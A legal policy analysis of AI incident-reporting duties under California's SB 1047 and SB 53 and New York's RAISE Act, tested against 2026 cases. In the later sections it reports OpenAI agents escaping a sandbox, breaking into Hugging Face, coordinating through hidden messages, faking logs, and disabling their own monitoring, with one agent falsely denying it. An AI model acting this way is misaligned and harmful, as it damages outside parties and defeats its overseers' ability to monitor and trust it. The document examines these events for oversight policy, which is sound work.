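SB 53's fine is smaller than SB 1047's but easier to impose, because SB 1047's depended on harm or an imminent threat. Monitor Daily's *Who's Monitoring the Monster?* lists failure to report an incident as itself a ground for the SB 53 penalty, but limits the penalty to large frontier developers. So a company with a model above the computing threshold and revenue below $500 million has the same duty to report, but does not face this fine if it fails to.

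A large developer can also be fined for violating its own published safety framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a company promised in its framework to report every theft of model weights to Cal OES, that promise could become enforceable even though the statute does not require companies to report every theft. The risk of fines gives companies a reason not to make such a promise.

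### The case for a narrow duty and the objections to it

Wiener told a legislative committee in 2025 that SB 53 was "a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill", according to a CalMatters transcript. In his statement in the July analysis, he promised reports of "certain, carefully defined" incidents. A list of concrete events answers the complaint that developers could not tell what SB 1047 covered, because a death is easier to recognize than a demonstrable increase in risk. An agency that receives a few serious reports can also read all of them.

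Politics also mattered, because after one veto Wiener needed a bill that the governor would accept. He told KQED in 2026 that he had worked hard with Newsom to produce one that was "meaningful and impactful". He still considered the law strong but did not think the work was finished. Legislators can amend SB 53 to widen its reporting duty, which is narrower than the one in SB 1047 that never took effect.

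On September 30, 2025, before the law took effect, the San Francisco Public Press reported that late changes had weakened the requirement to report hacking incidents and that critics saw loopholes in the state's ability to police AI safety. The law's own findings support the critics. Legislators wrote in them that reporting should keep public authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", yet three of the four kinds of incident become reportable only after harm has occurred.

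A spokesperson for Newsom answered later criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to which models and developers are covered, but not to what counts as an incident. The working group's plan was to start narrow and widen with experience, but a definition that produces hardly any reports provides little experience to learn from.

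Experts sympathetic to SB 53 see a similar gap. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, calls it "a critical first step" that can produce evidence for later policy, but concludes that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the guide's writers, helped lead the governor's working group. In November 2026 the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations, prepared by state officials in consultation with Cal OES, that include expanding incident reporting.

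### How Cal OES has run the system in 2026

Cal OES receives reports through a portal on the web pages of its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites developers and members of the public to file confidentially. Large frontier developers also use the portal to submit summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The office could learn from these summaries about a dangerous model that had not yet caused a reportable incident, but a developer summarizes only the assessments it chooses to make.

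The office has read the definition narrowly. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, testified at an Assembly hearing on August 10, 2026, that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the statute, but it doesn't settle whether a serious break-in by a company's own model is one of the routine incidents the law was meant to exclude.

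At the same hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". This is hard to check from outside because the confidentiality rule prevents the public from seeing whether the portal is empty. Even an empty portal could mean either that no qualifying incident has happened or that a developer has not reported one. Cal OES's page on the law gives no count of reports received. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, shows the first yearly summary as due on January 1, 2027, and lists none as filed.

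## New York's RAISE Act: a 72-hour deadline with a narrower definition

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has had two versions. The legislature passed the first in June 2025, a month before Wiener added incident reporting to SB 53. That version defined an incident much as SB 1047 had. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would replace most of it. In March 2026 she signed the replacement, which takes its definition from SB 53 and applies from January 1, 2027. Both versions set a 72-hour deadline, but the replacement requires developers to report much less.

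### The bill of June 2025

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill. The text that passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied its reporting duty to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train "frontier models". As in SB 1047, a model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Unlike SB 1047, the bill also covered smaller models trained to match a larger one, a process called distillation, if the computing power for the smaller model cost more than $5 million.

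The bill called a reportable event a "safety incident" and listed the same four routes as SB 1047, in the same order:

- **Unrequested behavior:** the wording is the same, except that New York wrote "frontier model" where California had "covered model or covered model derivative".
- **Model weights:** both texts list theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access and escape.
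- **Failed controls:** New York added the word "any" before "technical or administrative controls" but, like California, did not define a "critical failure".
- **Unauthorized use:** New York dropped the requirement that the use be "to cause or materially enable critical harm", which had repeated part of SB 1047's general threshold.

The two bills tied this list to risk differently. SB 1047 defined an incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm "by means of" one of the four routes. New York's bill defined it as an event of one of the four kinds that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk". New York's wording clearly required one of the four to happen, so a leak of the home addresses of employees who can unlock the weights would not have counted.

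New York's wording also suited events that reveal a danger without adding to it, such as a model's failed attempt to switch off its monitoring. A developer could still have argued that the risk had not "increased", but that argument is weaker when the rule covers evidence of increased risk.

The bill also counted any "known incidence of critical harm", so a catastrophe would have been reportable even if the user had permission to use the model and no control had failed.

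The RAISE Act defined critical harm more narrowly than SB 1047 did, as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. SB 1047 set its damage threshold at $500 million and had separate categories for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and other grave harms. If thieves stole a model that could guide people through an attack on a power grid but could not help with weapons, SB 1047 would have required a report and New York's bill probably would not have.

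The definition might also have excluded the theft of a model's weights. When a person inflicted the harm, the bill attributed it to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable and could have been prevented or mitigated by reasonable precautions. A developer with excellent security could have argued that no reasonable precaution would have stopped a foreign intelligence service. By that argument, nothing the thieves did could be a critical harm, so the theft was not a safety incident. An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill required only that the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely, which would have made the theft harder to exclude.

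### The 2025 bill's deadline, recipients and fines

The bill had the same 72-hour deadline and two triggers as SB 1047, so in the hypothetical theft of April 30, 2026, the report would also have been due at 3 p.m. on May 8. It would have gone to both the state Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. SB 1047 did not specify what a report had to contain, but the New York bill required the date, the reasons the event qualified as a safety incident and a short description.

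Under the RAISE Act, failing to report an incident would have been punishable even if no one had been harmed. The Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Under SB 1047, a developer that hid a theft that had not yet hurt anyone would probably have escaped the main penalty.

But New York's bill also gave the state fewer ways to discover a hidden incident. An earlier version required yearly outside audits and protected employees who warned the Attorney General of serious danger. Legislators removed both provisions before the bill passed. The bill had no rule on public access to incident reports, so what a journalist could see would have depended on the general exemptions in New York's Freedom of Information Law.

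### How much of the text came from SB 1047

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, wrote that the bill's provisions "mirror some of those" in SB 1047. The texts themselves are stronger evidence of a connection. Both bills list the same six ways of losing control of model weights in the same order, and both describe the start of the 72 hours in the same words. Drafters working independently probably wouldn't have done that, though they might both have chosen 72 hours, since many other laws use that limit.

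The earlier print is even closer to SB 1047. It voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its customers, and it required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" if a developer had structured its companies to avoid liability. Both clauses match SB 1047's almost word for word, as does the definition of an employee, which includes "unpaid advisors" who work on the risk of critical harm. These clauses were dropped before the final vote, but they leave little doubt that New York's drafters worked from the California text.

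California may have borrowed from New York in return. SB 53 requires incident reports to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. New York's bill had the same list, in nearly the same words, before SB 53 included any reporting requirement. American lawyers know the phrase "short and plain statement" from the federal rules for starting a lawsuit, so both bills could have used it independently, but the match across the whole list is unlikely to be a coincidence. The only evidence for this borrowing is the wording and the dates.

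The fines are a weaker clue. New York's $10 million and $30 million equal SB 1047's limits of 10% and 30% of training cost for a model that cost $100 million to train. New York's drafters may have worked out the figures that way, or they may just have chosen round numbers.

### What the governor negotiated

A New York governor can agree to sign a bill that has passed if legislators introduce a second bill to change it. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless legislators replaced its entire text with that of California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and Bores agreed on a text that largely follows SB 53 but keeps several parts of New York's bill. The 72-hour deadline was one of the most contentious points in the talks, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping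 AI Safety Law*.

GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI* quotes Hochul as saying that the law built on California's framework and created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. Consistency between the states is a good reason for a common definition, because a company with three days to decide whether an event is reportable can apply one test for both. A common deadline is less important, since a company that has to report to New York within 72 hours can send California the same facts that day. New York's limit could therefore become the working deadline in both states.

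The governor and the bill's supporters described the agreed deadline differently. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes Hochul as writing that the 72 hours would run from the developer's determination that an incident had occurred. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, an announcement that credits Gounardes and Bores with passing the bill, says developers must report whenever they "reasonably believe" an incident has occurred. The difference matters because a company can postpone a formal determination. The final text includes both triggers. Hochul signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert.

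### What developers must report from 2027

The amendment, New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the 2025 text with a new Article 44-B of the state's General Business Law. The article applies to models that developers build, release or run at least partly in New York. The duty to report now falls on anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, whatever the training cost. The amendment also removed the clause on distillation, so a small model trained to match a larger one counts only if it passes the threshold itself.

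The new law replaces "safety incident" with SB 53's "critical safety incident," which covers four kinds of incident. Three of them require harm to have already occurred. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two laws also define catastrophic risk identically. New York's law therefore has the same gaps as California's, including for thefts of model weights that have not yet led to an injury.

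This is a large retreat from what the sponsors first promised. When the Senate passed the bill in June 2025, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) gave the theft of a dangerous model as an example of a serious incident that companies would have to disclose. The amended law does not require the developer to disclose that theft.

### When the 72 hours begin

*Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026), the statute's reporting provision, gives a developer 72 hours from "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", or 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The first trigger resembles the one in the state's 2017 cybersecurity rule for banks and insurers, and the second has the same wording as SB 1047. A developer usually has grounds to believe an incident has occurred before it determines that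 one has, so the second trigger should normally set the deadline. The "or" between the triggers creates the same ambiguity as in SB 1047.

An early trigger helps little when the definition requires an injury. Suppose the amended law had been in force for the hypothetical theft of April 30. On July 10, the police tell the developer that a man has poisoned his neighbor with the help of the stolen model. The developer now has grounds to believe that the theft led to an injury, so its report to New York is due on July 13. SB 53 would give it until July 25. New York's deadline is 12 days earlier than California's, but still 74 days after the theft.

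The shorter deadline matters more when a model deceives its developer, because this kind of incident can be reportable before anyone is hurt. Suppose engineers find that a model has been forging its activity logs to hide repeated attempts to copy itself to outside machines, and their tests show that it could carry out a major cyberattack alone. New York would receive the report within three days, in time to ask which systems the model could still reach, while California might wait 15 days.

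Section 1422 of the New York State Senate's text also copies SB 53's 24-hour rule for imminent dangers to life. As in SB 53, the rule's main limit is that it does not cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

### Who receives the report and who can read it

Developers send reports to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department has received 72-hour reports of cyber incidents from those companies for years, and the law firm Jones Walker says it has an established reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement. The department is more of an enforcer than Cal OES, so developers may be less frank with it, but it also has more practice questioning companies about what went wrong.

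The office may pass reports to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. California requires officials to strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security before sharing a report, but New York makes this optional. The section does not stop the Attorney General from using a report against the company that filed it.

The reporting form must ask for the same four things as California's, and a developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report but does not have to. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), the office may consider requiring further information after a critical safety incident. It could therefore fix this weakness without new legislation by requiring the follow-up reports that SB 1047 lacked.

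The reports are exempt from the Freedom of Information Law, even after the office sends them to another agency. Starting January 1, 2028, a year later than in California, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

SB 53's rule for developers that follow a federal standard instead of the state's could leave Cal OES with no reports to review. New York also improved on this rule by requiring those developers to send each report to the state office and federal authorities at the same time.

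The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for each later one. These limits are a tenth of those in the 2025 bill. They do not depend on harm, but they apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A well-funded company with no sales yet must report incidents but does not face this fine for failing to do so. A late incident report carries no daily fine, although a large developer that fails to register with the state can owe $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

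### Preparations for January 2027

The new oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). It is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). On November 10, the state opened a portal where large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by January 1, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

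To register, a company must identify its main owners and name three people whom officials can contact. These contacts could help an official with a worrying tip reach the company in an emergency. Large developers also fund the office through fees, and the office must publish a list of those that have registered.

Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit's work also includes data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety (James, *Here’s What My Office Did This Week*, 2026).

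Matias and Zhang (2026) criticize the law's scope in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They argue that a threshold based on computing power cannot account for AI agents, whose risk depends on how much they do unsupervised, what tools they have and where people use them. They also want reporting duties along the whole chain of companies that deploy a model, because developers of openly published models often cannot see what goes wrong with downloaded copies. A wider duty would catch more failures, but it would also apply to many companies without the money or staff of a frontier developer. Matias and Zhang suggest lowering the cost of reporting, which would help these companies.

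In late October, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0, which would also require developers to report significant increases in a model's risk, or in its ability to automate research, within 72 hours. The bill, described in StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on developing frontier models over three years, even if they have no products on sale. State-licensed examiners would check the companies' safety practices and risk assessments.

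The proposal, which legislators have not passed, would bring back SB 1047's focus on rising risk and appears to go further. SB 1047 required a report only when there had been a theft, failure, misuse or unrequested act. Under the new bill, a developer might have to report that ordinary training had made its model much more dangerous.

### How the state laws compare

According to Chip Dispatch, Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315, which starts in 2027. Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 inspired the frameworks in both New York and Illinois. That influence need not extend to every provision. New York, for example, adopted California's definition of an incident but kept a much shorter deadline.

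| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | An event that demonstrably raises the risk of a critical harm by any of four routes | Death or injury from a loss of control or access to weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, or deception that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | An event of one of four kinds that gives demonstrable evidence of increased risk, or a known critical harm | Same as SB 53 |
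| Scale of the disaster | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
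| Trigger | Knowledge, or facts that make belief reasonable | Discovery | Knowledge, or facts that make belief reasonable | A determination, or facts that make belief reasonable |
| Recipient | Attorney General | Cal OES, or a suitable authority for the 24-hour report | Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | DIGIT, or a suitable authority for the 24-hour report |
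| Public access | No specific exemption | Exempt, with yearly anonymized summaries from 2027 | No specific exemption | Exempt, with yearly anonymized summaries from 2028 |

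## Whether SB 1047's definition would have covered the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts openly published AI models and datasets. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach. The breach is a good test of SB 1047's broader definition because it injured nobody and did limited damage, yet researchers had warned for years that something like it would happen.

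### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. To measure this accurately, it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and it ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The agents escaped the sandbox. They reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the test answers and broke into its systems to get them. KQED reported that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours.

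METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that the agents had been leaving one another secret messages inside OpenAI's systems. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) dates Hugging Face's disclosure of the breach to July 16 and OpenAI's announcement to July 21. OpenAI said that the agents were its own and ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

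OpenAI also notified the European AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the EU's AI Act. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the European duty was not obviously clearer than California's. The act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, disrupted infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and harm to property, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. But the European Commission's guidelines and the code of practice that OpenAI has signed both add serious cybersecurity breaches, which a company can recognize without first estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

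Cal OES has not explained clause by clause why the breach fell below SB 53's threshold, but most of its reasoning is easy to infer because three of the four clauses require an injury or a catastrophe, and the breach caused neither.

The remaining clause, on models that deceive their developer, presents a closer question. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought every element was uncertain, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The faked logs largely resolve that uncertainty. The clause's exception for tests designed to elicit deception does not help OpenAI much. Arnold and Llerena considered the last element, which requires the behavior to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest to satisfy, and a break-in with limited losses falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Cal OES can still rely on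 that element. But it gave its view to the Assembly on August 10, before METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their report later that month. Their findings make the question closer than Cal OES suggested.

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

### Which routes the breach fits

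Assuming that OpenAI's models were large enough to be covered, the breach fits two of SB 1047's four routes.

One type of incident in SB 1047's definition is autonomous behavior that no user requested. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, but only to solve tasks inside the sandbox. Nobody asked them to leave it or to attack another company, and OpenAI had deliberately denied them the internet access they needed to do so. A lawyer for the company could still have argued that OpenAI had requested the behavior by asking the agents to hack. That argument would be weaker if no person counted as the "user" of an automated test, because the behavior could then hardly have been at a user's request.

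The breach also qualifies as a critical failure of technical controls. The sandbox failed, and with the filters off it was the main barrier between the agents and the outside world. The filters themselves did not fail, because they were switched off deliberately. The sandbox failure was critical whether the word refers to the importance of the control or to how badly it failed. The agents also got around OpenAI's attempt to isolate them from one another.

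The other two clauses do not apply. The clause on escape covered a model's weights, and the agents acted on the internet without copying the weights there, although news reports described the models as having "escaped". The agents were seeking test answers, so this was not an unauthorized use aimed at causing a critical harm.

### Whether the breach raised the risk of a critical harm

Wiener's "multiple pathways" resolve only the easier part of the question, because under every one of them the breach had to have demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. So OpenAI would have had to consider which critical harm the breach might have made more likely.

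The attack on Hugging Face probably does not count as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, because the California Legislature's final text limited that term to systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. It fits better in the category for models that act with limited human oversight and do something that would be a crime if a person did it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said that "this cyberattack is a crime" (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state doing the same would probably have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. SB 1047 referred to California's Penal Code instead, but that code also makes unauthorized computer access a crime.

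The crime also had to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The only large sum in the public record is the $100 million in computing power that Delangue asked OpenAI to donate for cyber defenses. That sum is below the threshold and is not an estimate of losses. The breach was therefore not a critical harm itself, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it made one more likely.

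OpenAI would have had a respectable argument that the breach did not demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm. The agents had a narrow goal, and nothing suggests that they would have gone on to attack a hospital or a bank. Their abilities were the same before and after the breach, so one could say that it revealed a danger without adding to it. A stolen answer sheet could lead to $500 million of damage only through several further steps, and imagining those steps does not demonstrate a risk.

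The argument for reporting is stronger. While the sandbox held, agents with their filters off could do little harm to anyone outside OpenAI. Once it failed, hundreds of them were working together on the open internet, with stolen credentials and no effective supervision. This increased the danger until Hugging Face shut them out, and the bill did not require the increase to last. Many companies download models and data from Hugging Face, so an intruder able to tamper with those files could have harmed many of them too. The evidence was also unusually good because the agents had actually broken into a well-defended company, so OpenAI did not have to predict from test scores whether they could.

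SB 1047 would probably have required a report, and Wiener was probably right. This conclusion depends partly on the fact that the bill set no minimum for the increase in risk. If a court had interpreted the bill to require a substantial increase, OpenAI's argument about the agents' narrow goal would have been stronger.

The definition would have been harder to apply to a model that escaped without breaking into anything. On July 20, the day before it acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model after the model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The same two routes fit, but a post on a public website is weak evidence that a disaster has become more likely. OpenAI would have needed other evidence, such as test results showing what the model could do once it was online.

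### When OpenAI would have had to report

OpenAI wrote in its report on the Hugging Face breach that it saw models escaping the sandbox in late May and let the evaluation continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

SB 1047's deadline would have made little difference in the case of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI knew by July 21 that its agents were responsible, so its report would have been due by July 24. It had already disclosed their role publicly by then.

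The reporting duty could have made a difference after the escapes in May. If OpenAI had known enough by the end of that month to believe that the escapes had raised the risk of a critical harm, the Attorney General would have received a report in early June, more than a month before the agents got into Hugging Face. The escapes should have been enough for a report, because the test was designed to bring out the models' full hacking ability with their safeguards off, and the company could see that the remaining barrier was not holding. Still, OpenAI could have argued that nobody outside the company had been affected yet, and the case is less clear than the July one.

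A report in June would not have stopped the test, but the Attorney General could have asked why OpenAI was letting it continue. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of Encode AI, told Mission Local that there is still an "open question of what OpenAI knew and when". METR and Redwood Research could not answer it because they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how it handled the problem, and because OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since subpoenaed the company (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

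The Hugging Face case also had a victim that noticed the attack and spoke up. In May, OpenAI agents took over a German website and used it as a message board. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI executives learned of this weeks before Reuters revealed it in September but did not disclose it. Also in May, agents flooded a public library of software for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this incident to the European AI Office, according to LawAI.

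Both the Ruby case and the German website would have fit the definition's category for unrequested behavior. The Ruby case has the stronger link to a critical harm, because other companies build their own programs from such packages, and stolen credentials could have given access to far more important systems. The German website was worrying mainly because it showed that the agents were willing to coordinate out of sight, and SB 1047's wording was poorly suited to that kind of evidence.

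### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

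If nobody had asked the agent to enter the portal, the breach would have fitted SB 1047's route for unrequested behavior, but it would probably not have met the risk threshold. The bill's definition of critical infrastructure depended on effects in California, so an Australian health insurance system did not count. OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if it made some other critical harm more likely, such as an autonomous crime causing $500 million of damage, and access to a data portal can seriously violate privacy without doing so.

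If a breach of a government system had to be reported just because it showed that the agent might break into a more dangerous one, nearly every unrequested intrusion would have been reportable and the word "demonstrably" would have had little effect. The Hugging Face breach differs in scale, since there is evidence that hundreds of agents acted together, with their safeguards off, on a platform that many other companies depend on. On the known facts, the Medicare breach has nothing comparable, but it might have qualified if the agent had been able to alter medical records or payments.

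SB 53 did not cover the breach either, because the breach caused no injury and an agent does not deceive its developer just by entering someone else's portal.

Australia did not learn of the breach for three months. Even if the breach had qualified, SB 1047 would have been a poor remedy because the report would not have gone to those affected, as with the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

### The agents that weakened their own monitoring

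On October 20, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were too determined to finish their tasks. OpenAI added that it had no satisfying explanation.

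Under SB 1047, OpenAI could have argued that the agents were following instructions, so their behavior was not "other than at the request of a user". This argument is weak because misreading an instruction does not give an agent permission to act on the misreading. The provision on failed controls also fits, since monitoring is a technical control, but it required the failure to be "critical". The failure was probably not critical if the agents had reduced the detail of some records while other monitoring continued.

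As with Hugging Face, whether SB 1047 would have required a report depends on risk. These agents actually weakened the monitoring, so for as long as that lasted, a dangerous act was more likely to go unnoticed. But there also had to be evidence that the agents were capable of one. OpenAI may have supplied part of that evidence in August, when it said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a safety threshold at which it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks alone (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). If the October agents ran on Astra and could reach the internet, weakening their monitoring demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, and SB 1047 would have required a report. If they ran on a much less capable model, or other safeguards would have caught a dangerous act, it probably would not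 have.

SB 53's deception clause does not apply to the agent that made no false denial, because weakening the monitoring openly is not deception. The other agent did mislead OpenAI, but the clause covers deceptive techniques used "to subvert" controls or monitoring, and this agent had already weakened the monitoring when it lied. OpenAI could argue that the lie subverted nothing. The better view is that a lie that stops a developer from restoring its monitoring is part of the subversion, because it keeps the monitoring weakened for longer.

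The false denial may not have been a "technique". Language models often make false statements about their own actions by mistake, and a mistake is not a technique for getting around anything. This is hard to settle because OpenAI admitted it could not explain the behavior, and SB 53 leaves the first judgment to the company. OpenAI would also have had to find that the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is unlikely if it thinks its agent may just have been over-persistent. SB 53 therefore probably did not require a report, though of all the incidents apart from Hugging Face, this one comes closest to the law's deception clause.

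New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have handled these cases somewhat better because it counted evidence of increased risk, and an agent's false denial is evidence that a company cannot rely on its agents' reports. But the act set a higher threshold for damage, so the link to a disaster would have been harder to show than under SB 1047.

| Incident | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | SB 53 |
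|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Probably reportable | Probably reportable | Arguable, though Cal OES decided it was not |
| Medicare portal | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |
| Weakened monitoring, no denial | Depends on what the agent could have done | Depends on what the agent could have done | Not reportable |
| Weakened monitoring, false denial | Depends on what the agent could have done | More likely than under SB 1047 | Probably not reportable |

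The amended RAISE Act shares SB 53's definition and would give the same answers.

### Whether the models were large enough to be covered

These answers assume that the laws applied to the models involved. SB 1047 and SB 53 both set their threshold at 10^26 training operations, which no longer distinguishes the most capable models from others.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Neither law requires a developer to report an incident involving such a model, whatever the model did. SB 1047's broad clause on stolen weights would not have applied even if thieves had stolen one that could help design a pathogen. Mission Local notes that Anthropic's models have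 also broken into the systems of outside organizations. If those models were below the threshold, neither law would require Anthropic to report the break-ins, however it defines an incident.

The same may be true of the Hugging Face breach. According to LawAI, public data do not confirm whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the breach took more than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders cannot easily work this out. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have typically been too high, so a journalist or legislator who relied on them could wrongly believe that a model was covered.

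The fixed threshold has become a poor guide to what a model can do because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Computing power still matters a great deal, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level that took 10^26 operations at the end of 2024 would take about 3 × 10^24 two years later. Legislators in 2024 could reasonably expect the next generation of models to cross the threshold, but some models became more capable without crossing it.

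SB 1047 would have let the Government Operations Agency reset the computing threshold starting in 2027, too late for any incident of 2026. Even then, the agency could not have reached most of the models that Kaplan described, because the $100 million cost threshold would have stayed in place unless the Legislature changed it. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, a model trained with half as many would have cost $50 million and stayed outside the law however low the agency set the computing threshold.

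SB 53 has no cost threshold, but only the Legislature can change its threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that has trained one model above that threshold is a frontier developer, but under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack it must report only incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". It could therefore have to report an incident involving a large, older model but not the same incident involving a newer model that is smaller and more dangerous.

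Kaplan's figures support the warning about smaller models in Newsom's veto message, though Newsom later signed SB 53, which set its computing threshold at the same number of operations. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on September 18, Newsom asked officials for a new definition of a critical safety incident that would cover the loss-of-control incidents companies had recently reported. The order does not list the computing threshold among the subjects they had to address. A wider definition alone would leave the threshold in place, so another incident like the Hugging Face one could go unreported because the model was too small. The recommendations that the Governor of California announced in November go further by calling for baseline standards for all AI companies. That could close the gap if legislators also apply the reporting duty to all AI companies.

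LawAI's simpler proposal would require frontier developers to report qualifying incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, whether released, internal or still in training. Incidents would still have to meet the definition, so Cal OES would not be flooded with trivial reports. Developers would also no longer need to know how many operations went into a particular model before deciding whether to report. But the requirement would cover only companies that had crossed 10^26 operations at least once, so a new developer that built a dangerous model with fewer operations would not have to report incidents involving it.

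## Whether developers should report close calls

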